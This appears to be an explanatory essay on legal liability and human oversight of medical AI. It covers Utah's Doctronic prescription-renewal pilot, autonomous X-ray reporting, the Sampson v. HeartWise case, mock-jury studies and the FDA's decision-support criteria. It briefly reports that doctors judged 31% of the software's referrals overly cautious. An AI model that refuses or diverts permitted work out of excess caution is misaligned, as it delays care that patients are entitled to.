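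Even if the software made no serious errors in 250 renewals, its true rate of serious error could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000. (With no errors observed, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases.) An error rate that high might be acceptable for an allergy tablet but not for a blood thinner.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software referred 28% of requests to doctors, who considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious.

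Per 1,000 requests, the software recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor queried about 65 of these, and about 22 were approved by neither doctor. Those 22 are the most worrying because, in the third phase, most would go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them.

The doctors who reviewed these cases worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. The doctors and the software could also agree and both be wrong, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient did not mention her ulcer, for example, both could wrongly approve the blood thinner.

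Fortune (2026) reports the company's more impressive claim that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations and measures agreement on treatment plans, not renewals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the service opened.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

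This record is encouraging, but it reflects the work of both the software and the doctors, since a doctor had approved every renewal. The service was still in its first phase in August 2026. The agreement's initial term ended in October, and the state had to approve any extension. At the end of that month, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) still described Doctronic as testing renewals in Utah. So for most of 2026, the best-known example of autonomous prescribing was in practice a decision-support system.

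### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal goes out under the name and licence of a doctor employed by the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as a safeguard that puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". That is reasonable in the first phase, when the doctor reads each request. In the third phase, most renewals would carry the name of a doctor who had never seen them. If a patient sued her over one of these, she would be a clear example of a liability sink.

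Utah has partly relieved the prescription service's named prescriber of responsibility. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. This is a rare official example of relief based on how little the doctor had to do with the decision. The state's public account describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched", although the division has agreed not to enforce some of them.

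Despite this relief, patients keep all their usual legal remedies and could sue the doctor as well as the company. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, holds it to the same standard as a doctor. The state requires companies in these trials to carry such insurance or insure themselves, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm in their terms of use.

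Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but it does not determine who was at fault. If the software only has to meet a doctor's standard, the patient may still have to show that a competent doctor would have refused to renew the prescription. In its slides, the State of Utah lists changes to the service's terms and conditions "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the trial.

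The patient's regular doctor may know about the ulcer, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert her to the renewal and leaves patients to tell her. She can't have a duty to stop a renewal she has not heard of. However, the renewal appears in the prescription database, which many health records draw on. If she later sees it in the record and knows that the drug has become unsafe, she should contact the patient.

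The people who have the information needed to prevent the error are therefore not the people with the power to prevent it. One remedy is to give the software more of the information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the health record held by the patient's usual clinic, and the state's slides mention improved requirements for records and continuity of care. The record would reveal a documented ulcer without a doctor having to recheck every renewal, but it would not reveal an ulcer the patient had never reported.

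### Chest X-rays that no radiologist sees

Oxipit's software reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and removes them from the radiologists' worklist. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* explains that people regularly audit a sample of these reports. Oxipit is a client of Hardian Health, a consultancy, and the article gives no accuracy figures.

All three services are designed so that a clinician sees the patients the software flags, while most of those it clears get no immediate second look. The errors that go uncaught will mostly be false reassurances, such as a mistaken negative eye test, normal X-ray report or prescription renewal. Patients are also least likely to question these errors, because they have been told that nothing is wrong.

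Audits do little to protect a patient whose case the software gets wrong. If doctors review a random 10% of cases, they will not see about nine in ten of the errors, and they may find the rest too late. An audit is meant to show whether the software is making more mistakes than expected, or failing in a particular group of patients. A radiologist who never saw an X-ray should not be held responsible for a tumour the software missed on it. But a hospital that leaves the software running after an audit reveals a pattern of missed tumours knows about the fault and is able to act on it.

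### Liability without fault

The maker of LumineticsCore has volunteered to accept liability, but few other makers have. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that healthcare providers in most American states remain liable when they use an AI tool. Anderson sees Doctronic's insurance as a sign that technology companies may start to accept a share of the liability.

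In *The Price of Autonomy*, Pasquale (2024) argues that the law should not leave this to the companies. When software only assists a professional, he would require the patient to prove that the maker was negligent. When it replaces the professional, he favours strict liability, under which the maker and sellers may have to pay for preventable harm even if they were not at fault. In his hypothetical example, prescribing software decides whether a patient can have two drugs together, and the doctor cannot override it. Because the doctor is then no longer responsible for that decision, Pasquale would hold the companies that supplied the software liable.

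One of his reasons is that medicine has long required a competent professional to supervise new technology. He regards software that bypasses this supervision as defective and unreasonably dangerous. This argument is not very persuasive for LumineticsCore, because most family clinics had no eye specialist for the software to bypass. It applies better to prescription renewals, which a doctor would otherwise have to approve.

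Pasquale's argument about proof is stronger. A system can work well on average but poorly for a group missing from its training data. Under negligence law, the maker could defend itself against a claim from that group by showing that the system performs as well overall as the doctors it replaced. Strict liability would remove this defence. Pasquale would still let the maker argue for lower damages by comparing its system's performance with that of doctors, but the maker would then have to disclose data it might otherwise keep as a trade secret.

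Critics of strict liability worry that it deters useful products, and the eye test shows how it could. On the trial's figures, the test finds 211 cases in every 1,000 patients and misses 31. A maker under strict liability might have to pay whenever one of those 31 lost their sight, while an ophthalmologist who missed more cases would pay only if she was negligent. If the maker withdrew the test from clinics whose patients had no other way to get an examination, many of the 211 would go undiagnosed too.

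Pasquale accepts part of this. He allows that strict liability may be too harsh where doctors are scarce, since there is little reason to discourage people from using a machine if they have no human alternative. That concession could apply widely in Utah, where all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. Pasquale also notes that legislatures may limit compensation to avoid discouraging innovation.

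The strength of the deterrent would depend on the number and size of claims. Many missed cases would produce no claim, because the patient would have to show that earlier treatment would have saved her sight. If a maker paid one claim of $100,000 for every 1,000 tests, that would add $100 to the cost of each test, which might end the service. At one claim for every 10,000 tests, the added cost would be $10, which the maker could probably include in the price. LumineticsCore's maker accepted liability and still reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the test. This is some evidence against the deterrence argument, though a company that chooses its own contract terms faces less risk than one under a compulsory rule.

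It is also difficult to say when software has replaced a professional. Doctronic's software assists doctors in the first phase and would replace them in the third, although the program might be the same in both. Pasquale would count a system as assistive if a doctor stays available to take over when complications arise, as the FDA required for a machine that sedated patients. A company might then avoid strict liability by keeping a doctor on call, or perhaps just by putting a doctor's name on the prescription. A better test would be whether a clinician had assessed the particular decision before it took effect.

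### Whether a human check would help

Pasquale and the Utah regulators both treat human review as a protection. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors challenged this view in an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, they argued that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expected autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030, and argued that keeping a human in the loop could then make outcomes worse. They also warned that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills and become worse at checking it.

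John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which he called an art. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. This is a fair objection to replacing doctors altogether, but he did not address the claim that checking a machine's decisions can do harm. A patient may want a doctor to explain her eye test result but not to overrule it.

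Emanuel and his co-authors are probably right about the eye test. A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs would catch few of the cases the test misses, and might talk some patients with correct positive results out of seeing a specialist. She helps more by asking about symptoms and making sure patients go to their referral appointments.

Prescription renewals are less clear. When the first doctor in Utah asked for more information, the second doctor usually disagreed with the request, so much of the checking may have caused delay without making patients safer. But both doctors withheld approval from about 22 of every 1,000 renewal requests. If even one of those was for a blood thinner for a patient with signs of bleeding, the check may have been worth the delay to other patients. The published agreement rates do not show how many requests were like this.

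## A death in Alabama and mock trials of radiologists: where blame falls in court

A doctor's approval may or may not make a prescription renewal safer, but it lets the software's supplier blame someone else if the patient sues. The Supreme Court of Alabama considered this kind of defence in 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which Justia reproduces.

### A normal result

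Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic through a company called Isaac Health. The clinic used a heart-screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company.

Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into the company's software. The software compared each result with set protocols and marked it normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic. The report listed an ultrasound of the heart's main pumping chamber as normal. HeartWise received measurements from this scan but apparently not the images, and nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died. One of the clinic's doctors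 read the electrical tracing of Sampson's heart and also judged it normal, although a cardiologist who later testified for the family said the tracing was too poor to interpret.

In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson. According to his mother, the nurse advised him about his weight, exercise and tobacco but told him he was otherwise healthy. Sampson collapsed and died 17 days later. An autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

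His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death. She alleged that HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors had been negligent, and that HeartWise and the clinic had misled her husband about what the tests could detect. The trial judge ended the case without a trial, but the Supreme Court revived half of it.

| Allegation | Against | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The clinic and its doctors | Continues | They had never asked the trial judge to end it |
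| Negligence | HeartWise | Ends | It concerned medical decisions, which belonged to the doctors |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Continues | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud | The clinic | Ends | He was already there for his appointment when he saw its sign and brochure |

One judge would also have ended the fraud allegation against HeartWise, because Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister.

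### What the licence did for HeartWise

HeartWise argued that it had no duty to diagnose or treat anyone because, under the licence, the clinic kept final authority over patient care. The widow replied that a company owes a duty to people its mistakes could foreseeably injure, even if they have not signed its contract. She relied on an earlier Alabama case in which a hotel vending machine electrocuted a child and the court let a jury consider the distributor's liability.

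The court agreed that a serious mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. But under the licence, HeartWise could be held responsible only for entering measurements wrongly or using inaccurate protocols. The widow had alleged neither, and her experts did not say that the software should have flagged a problem. She complained that somebody had failed to interpret the scans properly, diagnose the disease and refer her husband to a cardiologist. The court held that these tasks were the doctors' responsibility. It added that Alabama's medical malpractice statute governs such errors, and both sides accepted that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

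HeartWise remained responsible for the content of its software, while the doctors were responsible for how they used it. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges proposed a similar division in Britain.

The ruling does not establish that anyone was at fault. The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors on procedural grounds, without considering how well they had treated Sampson. It did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or contributed to his death. It also did not hold that a licence can excuse a developer for bad software, because the widow had not properly alleged that the software was bad. The program applied protocols that a doctor had developed, so the court did not have to deal with a calculation that nobody could follow.

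The argument for relief would not help the doctors much on the evidence of the family's own cardiologist. He testified that the program suited people in their fifties, and he criticised the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a 29-year-old. The doctors could see Sampson's age, medical history and ultrasound images. If the cardiologist was right, they used the program on the wrong patient and had the information to realise it, so responsibility belonged with them, where the licence had left it.

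### The same clause when the doctor cannot check

A clause like HeartWise's would read the same even if the doctor had no way to check the result. Suppose a clinic licenses diabetes software on similar terms. A hidden inaccuracy leads the software to recommend insulin, and the doctor prescribes it. The contract describes the recommendation as assistance and the prescription as the clinic's decision. If the patient sues, the maker can reply that it never prescribed anything, even though the error arose in its software.

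This contract does not bind the patient, but it can influence a court's view of what the maker undertook to do. Under the Alabama court's reasoning, the patient could still sue over inaccurate content if he alleged it from the start and found an expert to support him. Sampson's widow argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed its program negligently, but her original complaint had not said so. A patient who does not understand the software may not know which mistake to allege.

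The doctor may not have agreed to the clause either. The two Alabama doctors owned the company that signed the licence, but a doctor employed by a hospital will usually have had no part in negotiating the contract that makes her the decision-maker, and may never have seen it.

Such a clause does not cover what a maker tells patients. In court, HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor has to interpret. The comparison is weak because an X-ray produces an image, while HeartWise's software gave a conclusion of normal or abnormal. HeartWise's brochure had told patients that the assessment would save months of searching for the right diagnosis. A maker that advertises a diagnosis to patients but licenses its software to doctors only as an aid may therefore still face a fraud claim, as HeartWise did.

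### The learned intermediary

In American law, the learned intermediary doctrine can have a similar effect without any contract. Under this doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns doctors does not also have to warn patients, because courts reason that the prescribing doctor knows the patient and can judge which risks matter. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine may also protect the developer of AI that advises clinicians. In its classic form, the doctrine covers only failure to warn, so the developer could still face a claim that the software was defective in another way.

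The doctrine assumes that the clinician can make use of the warning. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that this is backwards for language models, because the developer is better placed than the clinician to detect when a model has invented a convincing chain of evidence. The objection is persuasive for general warnings, but weaker for specific ones that the clinician can act on.

A developer loses this protection when its chatbot advises patients without going through a clinician. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a claim for defective design, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision. Disclaimers may protect a developer best when a clinician can take responsibility instead.

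Etkin and Joralemon think chatbots could nevertheless create a new duty for clinicians. They cite a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil, although taking the two together can cause dangerously low blood pressure. If patients commonly follow such advice, a court might find a doctor negligent for not asking about it. Asking takes little effort and could reveal something missing from the record. But such a duty would also make doctors partly responsible for software that neither they nor their hospitals chose.

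### Radiologists on trial

In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, reports almost no AI-related lawsuits. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

The best-known experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, with Michael Bernstein of Brown University as lead author. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 laypeople read about lawsuits against two radiologists. One had missed bleeding in the brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist had no AI, and in the others an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed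 it too. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives exact figures for the versions in which the AI was right. The table combines these with Brown's figures for the brain bleed.

| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | Just over 56% |
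| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% |

In the lung case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so participants judged her partly by what the software had done. For the brain bleed, an AI that agreed with her reduced the share against her by about 6 points, while one that disagreed raised it by about 17. Suppose that, of the bleeds she still misses after seeing the AI's results, the AI had flagged a share *p*. Taking the mock verdicts at face value, her average chance of losing a case is then

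72.9*p* + 50(1 − *p*) per cent

This exceeds the 56% she would face without AI when *p*, the share of her misses in which she had dismissed the AI's warning, is more than about 26%. Above that threshold, her remaining misses are harder to defend on average, but AI could still reduce her total risk by helping her miss fewer bleeds.

Some of the extra blame is reasonable. A flag on a particular scan is a reason to look again, and a radiologist who ignores it has less excuse than one who had no warning. How much less depends on how often the flags are wrong. In the emergency study of brain scans, radiologists rejected almost all of the AI's false alarms, but a juror sees only the one alarm that was right.

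That may be why, as Bettelheim reports, fewer participants ruled against the doctor when they were told the AI's error rates. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic", and that once they know it makes mistakes, they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the cases of disagreement well, but it fits the fall from 50% to 33% less well, because in that version the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Participants may have concluded that a bleed must be hard to see if a generally reliable system missed it too.

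### One look or two

The same research group then varied how the radiologist worked. In an experiment led by Michael Bruno of Penn State, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. In the case they read, according to AJMC (2026), doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent damage.

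*When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she looked at the scan once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% if she read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points.

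The second reading did not help this patient, since the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. But negligence concerns the care a doctor takes, so it is reasonable to judge her less harshly for taking more. A first reading without the AI also gives her an opinion of her own to compare with its result. Reading every scan twice takes time, though, and a hospital that buys AI to speed up its radiologists cannot also expect them to do that. If it doesn't give them time for both readings, they lose the protection.

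### When the advice is about treatment

In the radiology cases, the AI only had to detect an abnormality. When an AI recommends a treatment, jurors may also consider whether that treatment is standard. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. The second study included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

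Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

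| Dose the patient received | What the AI had recommended | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard | A nonstandard dose | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Nonstandard | The same dose | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | The standard dose | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Americans rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose, whether or not it was standard. All three groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. The physicians rated a nonstandard dose as highly as a standard one if the AI had recommended it, which suggests that medical experts may give AI advice considerable weight. But these physicians all came from four university hospitals and may be more comfortable with AI than most.

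Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. Their figures support this but also suggest that the law could discourage doctors from overruling AI. The effect is modest. Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think that a careful doctor could have made even the least popular decision.

### Blaming the hospital

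The public may also blame the hospital, depending on how the doctor and the AI work together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a study of three arrangements. In the first, the AI does the main task with limited oversight from the doctor. In the second, the AI produces a result and the doctor reviews or builds on it. In the third, the doctor works closely with the AI and combines its input with her own assessment.

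Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible in the third arrangement, and said they would be less likely to complain. People therefore seem to blame the hospital more when it gives the software a larger role. That is fair if the hospital decided how much the doctor would do. But the prospect of more blame gives the hospital a reason to present its doctors as closely involved in every decision, even when they don't have time to be.

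According to a 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas, doctors remain an obvious target for blame because people see them as controlling how the technology is used. Bettelheim adds that, according to the brief, physicians were consistently seen as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Legal claims also tend to target clinicians because such claims are usually easier to bring.

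Shefali Patil, one of the brief's authors, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* that it is unrealistic to expect doctors to interpret flawlessly a technology that its own creators cannot fully explain. She and her co-authors warn that the strain could lead to burnout and even to more errors. They want hospitals to help doctors learn when to rely on a system, instead of concentrating on each doctor's performance. That would help with faults the hospital can discover from many cases, but it would not help a doctor recognise a fault that nobody has found yet.

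### How far mock verdicts can be trusted

Both research groups found that a doctor is harder to defend when she has rejected advice that would have avoided the harm. This held for scans and for chemotherapy, and the chemotherapy result was similar in two countries. The experiments are much less informative about how often doctors would lose real cases. Most malpractice claims settle before trial. In real trials, jurors hear competing experts and see the patient or the family, and a good defence lawyer would bring up the AI's false alarms. A few sentences about an error rate changed many people's minds in the mock trials, so a day of expert evidence could change more.

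The two radiology experiments also tested only missed abnormalities, not harm from accepting a false alarm, such as an unnecessary operation. They therefore show the legal risk of wrongly overruling the machine but not of wrongly following it. Opinions may also change quickly. In Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein says that people's views of AI are evolving along with the technology.

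### Whether it is negligent to overrule a better machine

Mock jurors' reactions do not settle how the law should judge a doctor who overrules AI. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law the doctor is not negligent merely because the machine performs better on average. The legal test is what a reasonable doctor could understand and act on in the circumstances, and the machine's success rate is relevant but not decisive.

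Berz is responding to other legal scholars who argued in 2019 that malpractice law would require doctors to use diagnostic machines once these were demonstrably better than people. There is some support for this view in English law, because the *Bolam* test does not protect a common practice that has no logical basis. In one case, a court found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests when there was a small chance of serious harm. Doctors therefore cannot ignore a useful technology just because their colleagues do.

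Berz accepts that doctors may sometimes have to use or rely on AI, but only if a suitable institution has validated and endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its output for her patient. Some of that information must be available before anyone adopts the system, and some must come with each result.

Like Pasquale, she worries that a high average can hide harm to minorities. Suppose a machine is right for 950 of every 1,000 patients and doctors are right for 900, but among the 100 of those patients who belong to one ethnic group, the machine is right for 80 and doctors for 90. If doctors always deferred, there would be 50 fewer wrong decisions overall but 10 more in that group. A doctor who knew about this weakness could use her own judgment for those 100 patients and follow the machine for the rest, while one who did not know would do better, on average, to follow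 it for everyone.

The example supports Berz's view that a duty to rely on AI should depend on transparency. It also shows the weak point in her position, which is that patients may be worse off if doctors feel free to disregard an opaque system that is much better than they are. By her argument, a doctor who overrules such a system is not automatically negligent, but that does not make overruling it a good decision.

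Berz also argues that if a party controlled information about the AI and failed to keep or disclose it, the court may draw conclusions against that party. This would help a patient who cannot prove what went wrong inside the software, and would give makers and hospitals a reason to keep records. It could also count against a doctor who overruled the system and wrote nothing down. English courts already expect a doctor who departs from established guidelines to explain why. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to record their reasons whether they accept or reject the system's advice.

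Her argument is compatible with the mock-jury results, because she is describing how English courts should reason, while the experiments measured how people react to a doctor who turned out to be wrong. An English judge would rely on medical experts, and the ratings by German physicians suggest that experts may react the same way.

### Blame for following and blame for overruling

Doctors already risk a claim whether they follow bad AI advice or reject good AI advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that the risk of rejecting good advice could grow if AI becomes part of standard care. The head of The Doctors Company thinks it is riskier to follow AI when it departs from standard care, but the experiments suggest that rejecting it is at least as risky.

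Agreeing with the AI is only a partial defence for a radiologist. When both had missed the bleed, half of the participants still sided with the patient.

The pressure on a radiologist depends on the kind of decision. If an AI system flags a scan, her safest course is usually to order another test. A false alarm then brings the patient expense, worry and perhaps a biopsy, but it is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Bernstein expects more of this defensive medicine, and his co-author Grayson Baird says that radiologists already feel growing pressure not to disagree with AI. The American Medical Association has responded to such fears by asking for legal protection.

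When the AI recommends a treatment, the doctor often has no equally safe course. Either dose could harm the woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor had to give one of them. A jury can fairly ask whether the doctor acted on any specific reason she had to doubt the recommendation. If she had none, a jury that blames her for choosing the wrong dose is judging her by an outcome she could not have foreseen.

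## American and European rules that assume the clinician can check the machine

A jury considers whether a doctor could have caught an error only after it has harmed a patient, but regulators have to consider this before the software reaches a clinic. In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that a person can oversee them.

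### The American test

A company that sells a medical device in the US has to follow FDA rules on matters such as manufacturing quality, labelling and reporting injuries, and often needs the agency's permission before it can start selling. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The exemption takes up part of one long sentence in the US Code, which the FDA divides into four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

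1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

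Under the first criterion, every tool that analyzes medical images is a device, including the brain-scan software whose false alarms radiologists were good at rejecting. The exemption therefore depends on both the kind of data and how well a clinician can check the result.

The fourth criterion comes closest to the argument for relief, because it makes opacity a reason for the FDA to regulate the software. But it concerns what the maker intends, and nobody has to show that clinicians actually review the basis for the software's recommendations. A maker that considers its software exempt does not have to ask the FDA first. The agency can regulate exempt software if it finds that using it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but it must first publish its evidence and a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comments.

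### What changed in 2026

The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, corrects one issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the January revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, did not consider it a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the FDA had made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

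The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers a clinician options, so software that gives a single recommendation fails it. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that such software still does not satisfy the third criterion, so the FDA could decide to enforce the rules later. According to the National Law Review, the guidance also does not explain how the agency will judge whether there was only one appropriate option. If the diabetes software recommended only insulin when another three months of diet and exercise would have been reasonable, it would probably not qualify for this leniency, whereas a list of both options could meet the criterion.

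The FDA also moved its discussion of urgent decisions and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. In 2022 it had treated both as signs that software was replacing the clinician's judgment. The version of 6 January kept some of the older wording on urgency, which the correction of 29 January deleted from two pages. Several examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

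The practical effect is small, because software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still does not qualify. The FDA reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure and can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can therefore fall outside device regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours cannot.

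For less urgent software, the FDA recommends that the maker state the software's intended use, the patients it is meant for and the data it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, which patients the data came from and how well the software performed in clinical studies. With each recommendation, the clinician should see the relevant facts about her patient and whether any data were missing or corrupted. The guidance is not binding, and makers may use another method that lets clinicians review the basis for each recommendation.

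### An interaction alert and a deterioration score

Two invented products show how the test works. The first is an alert for doctors prescribing drugs. A patient takes simvastatin for his cholesterol, and his doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise the level of simvastatin in his blood and cause severe muscle damage. The alert names both drugs, quotes the warning in the approved labelling and shows when somebody last confirmed the patient's list of medicines.

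The second product is for hospital wards. Every hour, a neural network uses a patient's heart rate, oxygen level and blood tests to produce a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that he will deteriorate within 12 hours. If the score is above 80, the product tells the nurse to call a doctor, but it does not explain the score.

| Criterion | Interaction alert | Deterioration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Passes, because it uses a list of drugs | Fails, because the hourly readings form a pattern |
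| 2. Medical information | Passes, because it uses the record and approved labelling | Fails, because the FDA does not treat a pattern as medical information |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Passes, because the FDA lists interaction warnings as an example | Fails, because it gives a specific instruction |
| 4. Independent review | Passes, because the doctor can read the rule and has time to do so | Fails, because the decision is urgent and the nurse cannot see the basis |

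The alert is exempt, and the doctor can check it without knowing anything about the software. She can read the labelling and ask the patient about his medicines. If he says he stopped taking simvastatin last month, she has a reason to override the alert. If she dismisses the alert unread and he suffers muscle damage, she should be held responsible for the harm, because she had the control and the knowledge to prevent it.

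She is in a weaker position if the maker left this pair of drugs out of its table, because no alert appears and she has nothing to review. The fourth criterion covers only the recommendations that software presents, although the FDA recognises that a missing alert can mislead clinicians. The death that Prictor described followed a failure of this kind. The doctor in that case knew the rule, but a doctor might reasonably not know the rule for a rarer combination. Because the alert is exempt, the FDA would not have examined the table before the product went on sale.

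The deterioration score is a device, so the FDA can examine some of what the nurse cannot. She also benefits from its stated intended use and from the maker's duty to report serious injuries, which may reveal a fault. But device status doesn't guarantee that a product helps patients. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three of them on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

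Classifying the software as a device does not remove the nurse's duty to intervene either. If the score is 12 but the patient is grey and confused, she should call a doctor, because she can see signs that the software cannot detect. If he looks well and his readings are unremarkable, but he collapses after the software missed the risk because of a hidden flaw in its training data, the argument for relieving her of responsibility applies. The FDA's classification does not change that conclusion, though it does indicate that she was unlikely to be able to check the software.

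The maker might redesign the score to avoid regulation. It could meet the first two criteria by replacing the hourly readings with blood tests and occasional measurements of vital signs, but an alarm about the next 12 hours would still fail the others. The maker could also turn the product into a planning tool that estimates the chance of readmission within 90 days and lists options for follow-up care. That tool could still fail the fourth criterion if it disclosed too little. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The software is not for urgent decisions, and its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it fails the fourth criterion because clinicians cannot see which data it used, how varied the training cases were or what most influenced the recommendation.

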